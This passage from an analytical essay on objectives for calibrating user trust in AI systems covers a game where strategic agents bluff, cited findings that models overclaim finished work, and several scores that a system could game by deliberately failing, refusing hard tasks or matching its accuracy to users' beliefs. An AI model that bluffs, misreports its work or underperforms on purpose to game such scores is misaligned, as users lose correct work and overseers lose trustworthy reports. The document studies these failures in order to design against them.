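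In a simplified case with the game's payoffs, a strategic agent faces 100 tasks, half of them easy. It gives a high report on every easy task and bluffs on 28 of the 50 hard ones, or 56%. An honest agent would have gained the user 12.5 points over working alone. The naive user still gains those points on the easy tasks but loses 12.6 on the bluffs, so she would be slightly better off with no agent. The sophisticated user works out that tasks with a high report succeed 59.9% of the time, just below her threshold of 60%. She therefore does every task herself and gains nothing from the agent, even though her trust is exactly right.

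The full calculation covers both rounds and many mixtures of honest and strategic agents. The naive user loses 68% of the potential gain from honest delegation. Of that loss, 71% comes from information that the reports no longer carry, which no user can recover. A sophisticated user would avoid the other 29%. When users start out 90% confident that the agent is honest, and are right on average, the unrecoverable share rises to 95%. A sophisticated user would then act much as a naive one does, so knowing about the bluffing gains her little.

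The sophisticated user also needs to judge the mix of agents correctly. If every agent is strategic and more than 73% are able, a user who knows the reporting rule but misjudges the mix does worse than the naive user, because she turns away agents that would have served her well. When all agents are strategic, the naive user loses 562% of the potential gain if none are able, and still loses 36% if all are.

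These percentages are less certain than the argument behind them. The experiment measured only first-round reports, and about two thirds of the naive user's loss comes from the second round, where the calculation assumes that strategic agents always report high. The calculation also applies an able agent's bluffing rate to less able ones, although the model bluffed 11 percentage points less when told in a similar prompt that its ability was low. However, the 68% comes from the prompt that produced the least bluffing, and the loss was 85% under another prompt. Across the prompts, the loss was more closely related to how informative the reports were about the tasks than to how often they were false.

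### How far the result carries

The proofs cover two rounds. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the second can stand in for the rest of a longer relationship, but they don't prove that agents would behave the same way over many rounds. Their simulated user follows a formula that considers only the current round, so she never delegates a task just to learn about the agent. She also can't check an answer before accepting it, though real users often can. In a pilot study with 180 people, reported in *Position: Uncertainty is a Strategic Signal in Human–AI Decision Making* (Doula, Herzog and colleagues, 2026), feedback on each item and a score for the user roughly halved blind acceptance of wrong recommendations.

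The experiments used one model, which was told that it was strategic and should maximise its fees. They show that it can bluff when bluffing pays, but not that it would bluff as an ordinary assistant. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Tosato, 2026) tested 12 models on file reviews and found that they left at least one file unread in 68% of runs. In 80% of those runs, the final response either claimed a complete review or did not disclose that files were unread. This suggests that misleading reports are common in more ordinary work, but the test does not establish intent, so it can't show that fees or reputation contribute to them.

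The most important assumption is that the agent earns its fee for being hired, whereas the training rewards described earlier depend on whether the answer is right. Giving the agent its fee only when it succeeds would not be enough to make it honest in the last round, because a bluff on a hard task would still earn 0.015 points on average and a low report would earn nothing. Adding a penalty of more than about 0.018 points for each failure would make the bluff lose points on average.

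## Objectives that score the user's belief

The user in the delegation game knew exactly how far to trust each report, so a check of her calibration would have found nothing wrong. Whether a designer notices such a problem depends on the formula that scores her trust. There are five natural candidates:

1. The one-sided penalty on over-trust, averaged over all tasks.
2. The gap between average trust and average reliability.
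3. The mean squared gap within each kind of task.
4. The Brier score of the user's trust.
5. The system's accuracy minus that Brier score.

The first four objectives are penalties, so lower is better, and the fifth is a reward. The table applies all five to the variants of the running example. These scores and the derivations from them below are arithmetic on a hypothetical case, not published results.

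| Variant | Over-trust | Average gap | Squared gap within kinds | Brier score | Accuracy minus Brier | Tasks right, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informative trust (0.9 on easy, 0.5 on hard) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.53 | 77.5 |
| Uniform trust (0.7) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.49 | 70 |
| System reports half the hard tasks as easy | 0.07 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 73.75 |
| Warning lowers trust to 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 65 |
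| System levelled at 50%, trust 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 65 |
| System always wrong, trust 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 65 |
| System wrong on all hard tasks, trust 0.9 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.405 | 77.5 |
| System gets easy tasks only, trust 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 77.5, or 45 if nobody does the rest |
| Trust of 0.7 and 0.5, system unchanged | 0 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 77.5 |
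| Same trust, system cut to 70% on easy tasks | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.23 | 0.37 | 67.5 |

Informative trust gets a perfect score on the first three formulas, but so do five of the degenerate variants. The strictest of the three, the gap within each kind of task, detects uniform trust, bluffed reports and the general warning, but it is zero whenever the system has changed its performance or its tasks to fit the user's trust.

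The Brier score also detects two of those changes, because it gets worse when the system levels its accuracy at 50% or lowers it to match the user's belief. But three degenerate variants score better than informative trust, and the system that is always wrong scores best.

Subtracting the Brier score from accuracy ranks informative trust above everything except the system that gets only easy tasks. A heavier weight on accuracy would widen that system's lead, because it is more accurate on the tasks it handles. No weight can fix this, because none of the five formulas counts tasks that never reach the system.

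A designer who worries mainly about over-trust can use the safe reward from Tan and colleagues instead of a one-sided penalty. It penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, giving c for a right answer and c + ln(1 − c) for a wrong one, where c is the stated confidence. If the user's trust replaces c and the system is right 70% of the time, trust of 0.9 scores 0.13 points below accurate trust, while trust of 0.5 scores only 0.05 below it. The Brier score deducts 0.04 for either error. The safe reward still ranks informative trust first (0.41), uniform trust second (0.34) and the general warning last (0.29), so it doesn't favor lowering trust everywhere. Like the log score, it needs a cap, here on T.

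### What accuracy minus the Brier score measures

The ranking in the fifth column doesn't match the number of tasks that end up correct, because the formula doesn't account for how well this user does on her own. A system that fails every hard task scores lower than uniform trust (0.405 against 0.49), although the user ends up with 77.5 correct tasks instead of 70.

Suppose instead that many users share the same trust T, that their own success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each relies on the system when T exceeds her own rate. If the system is right, a share T of them rely on it and succeed, and those who work alone add (1 − T²)/2. If it is wrong, only the (1 − T²)/2 remains. Both cases fit one formula:

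average success rate = ½ (1 + accuracy − Brier score)

So the fifth objective measures how well such a group of users would do. They would get 76.5% of tasks right with informative trust, 74.5% with uniform trust, and 50% with a system that always fails, the same as they would get alone. When the system gives up on hard tasks, the average falls to about 70%, because the weaker users lose an attempt that was better than their own. This result is another reason to weight accuracy and the Brier score equally, besides the fact that this weighting is safe. Real users' abilities are not spread so evenly, and a designer who knows them could count completed tasks directly.

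Foster and Hart (2026) show in *Proper Calibeating* that any decision based on a forecast produces a proper scoring rule, whose penalty is the loss from that decision. They prove that the calibration part of this score equals the forecaster's regret, which is how much she could have gained by responding differently to the same forecasts.

In the running example, the user's loss is the number of tasks she gets wrong. After the general warning she gets 65 tasks right, which is 12.5 fewer than with informative trust. Five of those are regret, because the system succeeds 70% of the time when her trust is 0.5, and she would have done better to rely on it. She loses the other 7.5 because she can't tell easy tasks from hard ones. Uniform trust of 0.7 removes the regret, because she then makes the best use of a single level of trust, but she still loses the 7.5.

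Foster and Hart also show that calibration under the Brier score carries over to every bounded proper score, but that comparisons of informativeness don't. In their counterexample, the comparison between two perfectly calibrated forecasters comes out differently under the Brier score than under another proper score. Two designers using different proper scores could therefore agree that users' trust is calibrated and still disagree about which interface informs users better.

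### When the system cannot change the user's trust

A language model that states its own confidence can fail and admit it in the same answer. A user's trust may change much more slowly. If T stays fixed while the system chooses how hard to try, the expected Brier score is

T² + R(1 − 2T)

This is linear in R. The score improves as the system becomes more reliable if T is above one half, but if T is below one half, it improves as the system fails more often and is best at R = 0. When T is exactly one half, the score is 0.25 whatever the system does.

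In the running example, a warning that lowers trust to 0.5 on every task therefore removes the system's incentive to try. If a stronger warning lowers trust to 0.4, the system gets a better Brier score by failing every task (0.16) than by making its best effort (0.30).

Adding a reward of w for each right answer changes this. The expected reward becomes

wR − T² − R(1 − 2T) = R(w − 1 + 2T) − T²

which never falls as R rises, whatever the user's trust, provided w is at least 1. With a smaller weight, the system gains by failing whenever T is below (1 − w)/2. At w = 0.5, for example, this affects users whose trust is below 0.25. A weight of at least 1 on correctness is equivalent to a weight of at most 1 on the Brier score, the limit that Tan and colleagues found for stated confidence.

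At w = 1 the incentive is safe but can be weak. The slope is 2T, so if a user's trust T is 0.1, raising reliability by ten percentage points adds only 0.02 to the score. With w = 2 it would add 0.12. A designer who expects sceptical users therefore has a reason to set w well above the minimum.

The squared gap instead rewards a system for becoming less accurate until its accuracy matches the user's trust. A reward for correctness can prevent this too, but its weight must be at least 2(R − T), where R is the accuracy the system could achieve and T is the user's trust. If the system could be right 90% of the time and trust is 0.7, the minimum weight is 0.4. A weight of 2 is safe for every possible user.

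All of this assumes that failures don't change the user's trust. If they lower it, a weight of 1 on accuracy may not be enough to keep deliberate failures from raising the score. Accuracy minus the Brier score simplifies to T(2R − T), which is 0.09 for a user whose trust is 0.9 on hard tasks that the system gets right half the time. Suppose the system deliberately fails one extra hard task in twenty, and this lowers her trust to 0.5. The score rises to 0.20, and w would have to exceed 3.2 for the deliberate failures to lower the score. If the system instead told her truthfully that it gets half of these tasks right, and she believed it, the score would be 0.25.

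### Passing a calibration test without knowledge

A long record of calibrated trust doesn't prove that anyone knows when the system is right. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, treat forecasting as a game in which Nature picks a sequence of events and a forecaster picks a method of forecasting them. If the forecaster can't randomise, some sequences will make her forecasts miscalibrated. For example, it might rain whenever she gives a chance of rain below 50% and stay dry otherwise. But if she can randomise, she can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the observed frequencies, whatever the sequence.

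Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof. If the forecaster knows in advance how Nature will randomise, though not the result, she can work out the chance of rain each day from the days before, round it to one of a fixed set of values, and end up nearly calibrated. So she has a good reply to every strategy Nature could use. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, so by the minimax theorem she loses nothing by choosing first. She therefore has a single randomised strategy that keeps her nearly calibrated on every sequence, even one she knows nothing about.

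An AI system could use a strategy like this to display a confidence level next to each answer, using only the record of which past answers were right. A user who believed the display would have calibrated trust in the long run, even though neither she nor the system could tell good answers from bad. People are unlikely to follow such a strategy in their heads. But training that rewards calibration gives a system no incentive to develop real self-knowledge rather than a procedure that gets the same score.

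The later paper also gives an example of the opposite error. Suppose it rains every second day, and a forecaster says 10% before each dry day and 90% before each wet one. She isn't calibrated, since it never rains when she says 10%. Yet her Brier score is 0.01, far better than the 0.25 of a calibrated forecaster who always says 50%. Unlike the calibration error, the Brier score ranks the two forecasters correctly.

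More elaborate tests have the same weakness. Foster and Vohra describe Alvaro Sandroni's proof that if a test reaches a verdict after a finite time and almost always passes a forecaster who knows the true probabilities, an ignorant forecaster can almost always pass it too by using a randomised strategy. The theorem sets no limit on how much computation this strategy takes. Lance Fortnow and Vohra found a fast test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by solving a kind of factoring problem that most computer scientists believe is intractable.

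Proper scores have this difficulty too, because nobody knows in advance what the best possible score is. A user whose trust is always 0.7, in a system that is right 70% of the time overall, gets a Brier score of about 0.21. The user could improve on that by telling easy tasks from hard ones, but not if the system is right 70% of the time on every task. Foster and Vohra conclude that proper scores are good for comparing forecasters but not for validating a single forecaster. For trust, this means using them to compare two interfaces to the same system on the same tasks, rather than to set a target such as "below 0.2".

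### Calibration scores that reward misreporting

Even someone who knows the true probabilities can sometimes get a better calibration score by stating different ones. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a repeating block of three events. If the events are tasks, the system has an even chance of succeeding at the first task in each block, always fails the second and always succeeds at the third. An honest forecaster who knows this gives the chances of success as 50%, 0% and 100%.

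Over 100 blocks, the number of successes on the even-chance tasks will typically differ from 50 by about four, so honest forecasts will show a small calibration error. A dishonest forecaster can eliminate this error. If the system succeeds on the first task, she says 50% for the second, which she knows it will fail. If it fails the first, she says 50% for the third, which she knows it will complete. Every block then contains one success and one failure at 50%, so her calibration error is zero. But her forecasts are worse, and her Brier score doubles from 0.083 to 0.167.

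Haghtalab and colleagues checked a range of existing calibration measures and found that almost all of them can reward misreporting. Proper scores are the exception, but they lack completeness, which requires an accurate forecaster's penalty to become negligible as data accumulate. The user with informative trust will have a Brier score of 0.17 however many tasks she does, so a designer can't tell from the Brier score alone whether trust is calibrated.

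One solution is to compute the calibration error on a randomly chosen subset of the events. The forecaster doesn't know which past errors will count, so she gains little by trying to cancel them. Under this measure, an honest forecaster's expected penalty is at most a constant multiple of the lowest any strategy could achieve.

Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, study forecasts made all at once, before any outcomes are seen. They prove that under all the calibration measures known before theirs, replacing every forecast with the average forecast never increases the error, and often lowers it. In one example, the true probabilities are spread between one third and two thirds. Stating them exactly gives an expected calibration error of at least one third, because no two forecasts are the same and each is compared with a single outcome. Saying 50% every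 time gives an error close to zero. A system graded on such a measure would score best by showing users the same confidence for every answer, which is the case of uniform trust.

Hartline and colleagues propose a measure that removes this advantage. For each cutoff between 0 and 1, it adds up forecast minus outcome separately for the forecasts below the cutoff and those above it. It then adds the squares of the two sums, divides by the square of the number of forecasts, and averages the result over all cutoffs. The expected result has one part that is zero for honest forecasts and another that doesn't depend on the forecasts, so honesty is always optimal.

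On the running example, however, the measure barely distinguishes informative trust from uniform trust. For a fixed list of 50 easy and 50 hard tasks, both have an expected score of 0.0017. Drawing the 100 tasks at random instead gives 0.0017 for informative trust and 0.0021 for uniform trust, and the difference shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The general warning scores about 0.042, so the measure does detect trust that is too low overall. But it can't penalize uniform trust much when the level is right, because such trust is calibrated and completeness requires its error to vanish. Another part of the objective therefore has to reward telling tasks apart.

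*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that when outcomes arrive one at a time, no calibration measure can make honesty exactly optimal and still separate calibrated forecasters from miscalibrated ones. In its simplest example, n fair coin flips come before n events that are certain to happen. If every coin lands on zero, a forecaster who honestly said 50% each time looks badly miscalibrated. She can fix her record by continuing to say 50% for the certain events, because half of all the events she gave 50% will then have happened.

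That run of zeros has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, so the proof doesn't rule out measures that are almost truthful. Gokul and colleagues build one from an existing calibration error by ignoring errors small enough to be due to chance and adding the Brier score with a small weight. Honest forecasts then come within a tiny factor of the best possible score. For someone designing an objective, the fix matters more than the impossibility, and it is again to include some of the Brier score.

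### Finer groups and the data they need

Uniform trust passes a calibration test on all tasks together but fails separate tests on easy and hard tasks. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced a general version of this idea, multicalibration, which requires predictions to be calibrated within every group in a large collection. The requirement was meant to protect people from discrimination by predictions that are accurate on average but wrong for their group.

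The choice of groups matters as much as their number. In an example from Foster and Vohra's 2011 paper, the weather alternates between two wet days and two dry days, and a forecaster always gives a 50% chance of rain. She passes a test that checks odd and even days separately, because it rains on half of each. She would fail a test of only the days that follow two dry ones, because it always rains on those days. Similarly, a designer who grouped tasks by topic would miss uniform trust if every topic contained as many easy tasks as hard ones.

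One useful way to form groups is by the user's confidence in her own answer. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) shows that calibration within such groups is enough for a rational user to make optimal decisions with the AI's help. Its data from four decision tasks suggest that people decide better when the classifier's confidence has the required relation to their own. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) tested this in a guessing game, using a multicalibration algorithm to adjust the AI's confidence for one group of players.

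Suppose the user in the running example is still right 65% of the time alone, but with 75% on the easy half of the tasks, where she feels confident, and 55% on the hard half. The system is right on 90% of the easy tasks and 50% of the hard ones, but it displays 70% for every answer, which is calibrated overall. She does the easy tasks herself, because 75% is higher than 70%, and relies on the system for the hard ones. She gets 62.5 of 100 tasks right, fewer than the 65 she would get without the system. If the display were calibrated separately for the tasks on which she feels confident and those on which she doesn't, it would show 90% and 50%. She would then rely on the system for the easy tasks, do the hard ones herself, and get 72.5 right.

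Finer groups need more data. Measuring a success rate near 50% to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 96 tasks, and to within five takes about 384. The running example's 50 hard tasks give a margin of about 14 points, just enough to detect a gap of 20. Groups can also overlap. Ten yes-or-no features divide tasks into as many as 1,024 combinations, and measuring the success rate in each to within ten points could take nearly 100,000 tasks.

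*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) works out how much data it takes to learn a predictor with a calibration error of at most ε in every group. With no groups, a constant prediction is enough, and the data needed grow as 1/ε². The growth rate is the same for any fixed number of groups, although the amount of data may double with each group added. If the number of groups can grow as ε shrinks, the data needed grow in the worst case as 1/ε³, apart from logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data instead of four.

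Small groups also make the gap itself misleading. If a group contains n tasks, its true success rate is s and the user's trust is T, the expected squared gap between her trust and the recorded success rate is

(T − s)² + s(1 − s)/n

The second term is noise. With informative trust, it averages 0.0034 when each group has 50 tasks and 0.034 when each has five, which is almost as large as the 0.04 difference between informative and uniform trust. With one task per group, the finest possible grouping, the formula gives the expected Brier score, which has the advantage that nobody needs to know beforehand which tasks are easy. But the noise term also falls to zero when the system always fails, so measuring the gap on very small groups gives the system the same incentive to fail as the Brier score does.

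## What must be held fixed for the objective to work

Even a proper scoring rule applied to the user's belief assumes that three things are fixed: the tasks, the system's performance and the standard for a correct answer. A system that can change any of these can improve its score without telling the user anything. Designers can fix each one by adding a requirement, but every such requirement has a drawback. Preventing the system from influencing its users is harder still, because calibrating their trust is a kind of influence.

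### A task list that the system cannot change

In the running example, accuracy minus the Brier score was highest for a system that took only the easy tasks. When the user's trust equals the success rate p, a task contributes p − p(1 − p), or p², on average. That is 0.81 for an easy task and 0.25 for a hard one. Since the score is an average over the tasks the system handles, every hard task it accepts lowers the score.

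The remedy is to draw up a list of N tasks in advance and always divide by N:

score = (1/N) × sum over the whole list of [outcome − (T − outcome)²]

A task the system doesn't do has an outcome of 0. If the user knows the system won't do it, T is also 0 and the task adds nothing, whereas an attempt with accurate trust adds p². Declining a task therefore never raises the score. The system that takes only easy tasks now gets 0.405, compared with 0.53 for informative trust and 0.49 for uniform trust. If the user still gave the hard tasks a 90% chance of success, each refusal would subtract 0.81 and the total would be zero.

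This rule counts a refusal as a failure even when it is good triage, because the score is 0.405 whether the user does the hard tasks herself or nobody does them. To distinguish these cases, the designer has to record how each task on the list ended. The designer also needs to know the user's trust on tasks she has stopped bringing, which means asking her about those tasks or paying people to attempt them.

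A harder problem is that people's needs really do change. Suppose the user changes jobs and no longer has 20 of the 50 hard tasks. On the old list the system's score falls from 0.53 to 0.48, although it did nothing wrong. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) compares eight objectives for AI systems whose users' preferences change. One of them judges a system by the preferences people would have had without it. For a task list, this suggests a control group of similar users without the assistant. If the control group drops the same 20 tasks, the designer can remove those from the list, and the score over the remaining 80 is 0.60. If users with the assistant drop all 50 hard tasks but the control group drops only those 20, the other 30 still count as failures and the score is 0.51.

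Carroll and colleagues object that using this baseline means giving up on the AI improving people beyond what would have happened anyway. Compared with the control group, an assistant that taught its users to do hard tasks themselves would appear to have driven those tasks away.

Judging an assistant by the user's original wishes doesn't solve the problem either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves his original wishes keeps encouraging him to be one even after he has come to hate it. Judging by the user's final wishes is worse. An assistant that maximises a user's later satisfaction can soothe her worries about her health instead of helping her to eat better, and she will end up satisfied. For tasks, the control group seems the least bad standard, but someone still has to decide which departures from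 it count as harm.

### A floor under performance

A fixed list doesn't stop a system from doing the listed tasks badly. For that, a designer can require that training for calibrated trust leaves the system about as good as it would otherwise have been. For each kind of task:

success rate with the trust objective ≥ success rate without it − δ

Here δ is a small tolerance. The floor excludes the system that is always wrong, the one that fails every hard task, the one that scores 50% on both kinds of task, and the one that drops from 90% to 70% on easy tasks to match the user's belief. It has to apply to each kind of task separately, because a system that went from 90% on easy tasks and 50% on hard ones to 70% on both would keep its average while losing ten right answers on the easy tasks.

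Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) make a similar comparison in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, using what they call a policy baseline. They choose a default way of behaving that they consider trustworthy, work out what would have happened under it, and judge the system's actions against that outcome. Their baseline applies to the parts of the world that a system shouldn't manipulate, while a performance floor applies the same idea to the system's own success rate.

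To measure the floor, a developer could train two copies of the system, one with the trust objective and one without, and give both the same tasks. Measuring the difference between two success rates near 90% to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 1,900 tasks per copy if each copy gets different tasks, but only about 380 if both get the same tasks and one copy succeeds and the other fails on 4% of them.

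An offline test can miss a system that fails only when people are using it, so the developer should also compare the copies with and without trust training in real use. Randomly assigning each request to a copy would not be enough, because a system that steers its users has already changed which requests they send. Randomly assigning each user to one copy avoids this problem, but some users then get the copy without trust training, which may be worse at warning them.

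The tolerance on the accuracy floor also matters. The combined reward used by Damani and colleagues slightly lowered accuracy but made calibration much better. Most designers would accept that trade, but a floor with no tolerance would rule it out.

The comparison copy must also be free of the behaviour the floor is meant to prevent. The table-clearing robot, for example, had no trust objective, so a copy "without the trust objective" would have dropped the same bottles. For a system like that, the floor has to come from a version that doesn't model the person's trust, or from a direct test of the best the system can do.

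### The value of the user's decisions

A designer might prefer to skip beliefs altogether and measure whether people decide well. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, offer a way to do this. (This is Ziyang Guo, not the Guo who worked on the scouting robot.) They imagine a person who has her own answer and the AI's and must choose one. Her reliance level is how often she chooses the AI's answer when the two differ. The framework compares four scores:

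- the baseline, which is the better of always following the AI and always following the person
- the benchmark, which is the score of an ideal decision-maker who sees both answers and the task and picks the one more likely to be right
- the constrained benchmark, which is the best score that an ideal decision-maker could get with the same reliance level as the real person
- the real person's score.

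The loss then splits into two parts:

reliance loss = benchmark − constrained benchmark

discrimination loss = constrained benchmark − real score

Guo and colleagues divide both losses by the distance from the baseline to the benchmark to compare experiments. In the running example, the baseline is 70 tasks right, and the benchmark is 77.5 if the ideal decision-maker knows which tasks are easy. The table gives the losses in tasks and, for simplicity, measures reliance over all 100 tasks instead of only those where the answers differ.

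| User's trust on easy and hard tasks | Tasks right | Constrained benchmark | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 70 | 70 | 7.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5, after a general warning | 65 | 65 | 12.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 0 | 20 |

The total loss penalizes uniform trust, the general warning, and trust that is highest where it should be lowest. The split into reliance loss and discrimination loss is harder to interpret. Someone who relies on every answer, or on none, leaves no room for discrimination loss, so her entire loss counts as reliance loss even though her real problem is that she can't tell the tasks apart. A designer who took the label literally might try to reduce her reliance with a general warning, which would make things worse. Guo and colleagues acknowledge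 that fixing one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

The split is more useful for people who rely on the AI some of the time. Guo and colleagues reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and others, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. People working with the AI did better than either alone, but explaining the AI's answers brought no further improvement. The original researchers suspected that explanations made people rely on the AI too much. People did rely on it more than was ideal, but this caused very little of the loss. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of the AI's answers to accept, so adjusting these people's overall trust would have helped them little.

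A study on spotting fake hotel reviews shows why the benchmark matters. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained almost nothing by also considering their answers. An experiment like that can't show whether people use AI selectively, because the best policy is nearly always to accept the AI's answer.

The benchmark is hard to estimate when every task is different. In their main results, Guo and colleagues assume the ideal decision-maker knows the recorded outcomes, which overstates what anyone could achieve. Henrique and Santos's measure has a similar fault. As a check, Guo and colleagues also computed a lower bound by grouping similar cases and choosing the best response for each group, and their conclusions held. The method also requires the person's own answer before she sees the AI's. Chatbot users rarely write one down, and asking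 them to can change how they use the advice.

The benchmark also depends on the system. If the system levels its success rate at 50%, the best possible score is 65, the user scores 65, and the loss is zero. If it cuts its success rate on easy tasks to match a trust of 0.7, the benchmark and her score both fall to 67.5, and the loss is again zero. The losses of 12.5 and 10 appear only when the benchmark is calculated from the undamaged system, so this requirement depends on the performance floor.

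Even with a fixed benchmark, good decisions constrain trust very little. The user with trust of 0.7 on easy tasks and 0.5 on hard ones decides perfectly, but so would a user with 0.66 and 0.64, or with 1 and 0. These differences don't affect the score until the stakes change. Under the earlier penalty of one point for each wrong answer accepted from the system, the user with 0.7 on easy tasks stops using the system and earns 65, while accurate trust would earn her 72.5. If the penalty is four points instead, the user with trust of 1 on easy tasks keeps relying on the system and earns 57.5, although she would earn 65 working alone. A proper score of each user's beliefs would have detected both errors beforehand, which is a reason to keep one alongside the decision measure.

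### Trust that would have changed with the system

Trust can also match reliability by coincidence. Jacovi and Miller (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a well-funded project that produces both an attractive interface and a good model. Because the two may occur together, people who judge by the interface will often be right to trust the model. But if the model got worse and the interface stayed the same, their trust wouldn't change. Jacovi and Miller call trust warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it, meaning that changing what the system can do would change the trust.

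They propose a test with three steps. The researcher measures people's trust, then changes how good the system really is, for instance by handicapping it or replacing it with one that is always right, and then measures trust again. The size of the change indicates how much of the trust was warranted. A simple way to express it is:

response = change in trust / change in success rate

A response of 1 means that trust follows reliability exactly, and 0 means that it doesn't follow at all.

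Whether this excludes uniform trust depends on what the researcher changes. A user who trusts every answer at 0.7 because she has counted the system's successes would move to 0.8 if its success rate became 80% on both easy and hard tasks. Her response is 1, so she passes. But if the researcher lowers the success rate on easy tasks to 80% and raises it on hard ones to 60%, the average stays at 70% and her trust doesn't change on either kind. A user with informative trust would move to 0.8 on easy tasks and 0.6 on hard ones. A test for informative trust therefore has to change reliability on some tasks relative to others. This fits Jacovi and Miller's account of trust in a model's correctness. They describe a model that is right no more often than chance overall, but a user can reasonably trust it on some cases because an explanation reveals a pattern in its errors.

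Belief-matching, in which the system's performance shifts to match the user's trust, is harder to exclude. Suppose a user thinks the system is right 70% of the time. If no experience changes her mind, the test detects this because her trust does not respond to the change in success rate. But she may simply not have seen enough of the system before it got worse to match her belief. If the researcher then raises its success rate to 90%, her trust may follow and she passes, even though the system's performance had depended on her trust. To detect this dependence, the researcher also has to give randomly chosen users a more or less favourable account of the system and measure whether it then performs differently for them, which it should not.

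Requiring that trust be caused by a system's reliability still allows other degenerate solutions, in which the system performs badly and the user distrusts it for that reason. A person may distrust a robot because it dropped three bottles, or give zero trust to a system that always fails. Both cases meet the causal requirement, so excluding them also requires a minimum level of performance.

The test is also hard to run because people need time to notice a change. If a system's success rate falls from 90% to 70%, a user still has a 38% chance of seeing two or fewer failures in her next ten tasks, which would not be surprising from the original system. Jacovi and Miller add that trust requires risk, so asking people to rate a system on a trivial task doesn't measure trust. But an experiment with real stakes means degrading a system that people depend on. Improving the system for some users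 is easier to justify, though it won't show whether trust falls when it should.

Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) provide some early evidence in *CRiDiT*. They built a chatbot that keeps running estimates of the user's trust and its own trustworthiness, and observed 15 people using it for hiring, financial or legal tasks. A hidden researcher made some of the answers worse. The estimate of the user's trust did not change after 16 of 25 such flaws, and it sometimes rose and sometimes fell after the others. By Jacovi and Miller's definition, this suggests that much of the trust did not depend on the quality of the answers. But some participants may not have noticed the flaws, and a single bad answer gives a sensible user little reason to revise her view of a system. A lasting change in quality would be a fairer test.

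### The influence that calibration needs

All of these requirements try to stop a system from gaining by the wrong kind of influence. Farquhar and colleagues propose removing the gain at its source. They call a part of the world delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. The system's score then leaves out any effect that passes through the delicate part:

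score = reward from the chosen action, with the delicate part as it would have been under a default action

They illustrate this with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The short path is worth 10 points but a person is standing on it, and the long path is worth 1 point. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. When the person's position counts as delicate, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still there, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path.

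Farquhar and colleagues also tried the method on the simulated news recommender of Krueger and colleagues, treating users' interests as delicate. Interests still drifted, but more slowly, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Swapping learners between environments looked better at first but eventually led to more drift. Even a recommender that chose articles at random changed its users. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended effects are harmless. The method also requires a causal model of how the system affects people and some way to observe their beliefs.

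Treating trust itself as delicate would defeat the purpose. Suppose the user's trust is 0.7 on every task, and the system could mark the hard tasks so that she lowers her trust to 0.5 on those and raises it to 0.9 on the easy ones. Accuracy minus the Brier score would rise from 0.49 to 0.53. But if the score is computed with her trust held at 0.7, it stays at 0.49 however much she learns. Holding trust fixed is worse for the squared gap, because the system can then reduce the gap only by changing its performance. It can halve the gap by cutting its success rate on easy tasks to 70%.

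A more promising choice is to treat the user's goals and her selection of tasks as delicate and leave her beliefs about each answer open to influence. Farquhar and colleagues drew a similar line in the recommender, treating interests as delicate but letting the system earn loyalty through good service. The system could bluff or fail on purpose to change the user's beliefs, so the objective would still need a proper score and a performance floor.

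Carroll and colleagues reach a similar impasse with their eight objectives, all of which either reward influence that people might not want or are too cautious to be practical. When they forbid any influence on how people's preferences develop, doing nothing is the only optimal policy in most of their examples. They point out that influence may be the main reason to use a tutor or a therapy chatbot. Making a system short-sighted doesn't solve the problem either. Clickbait, for example, earns more reward only over a short horizon, because users lose trust later.

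Carroll and colleagues also propose a test called unambiguous desirability. A system passes if it does at least as well as having no system by the standards of every state of mind the user could end up in. For trust, the test should use actual results rather than the results each version of the user expects. Sceptical and trusting users both want more tasks done correctly, and an honest display that marks the hard tasks would achieve that. But the states of mind in the test include beliefs as well as preferences. A user who thinks the system is right 90% of the time expects to get 90% of tasks right by relying on it, so by her own estimate the display makes her worse off.

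### Measuring both sides on one scale

Comparing trust with reliability can go wrong if the two numbers measure different things. In all 15 sessions of Ding and colleagues' study, the participant appeared to trust the chatbot too little at the start, before typing any questions. The chatbot's trustworthiness started at 0.925, its underlying model's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test. Participants' trust initially averaged 0.658, calculated from a questionnaire with answers from 1 to 7.

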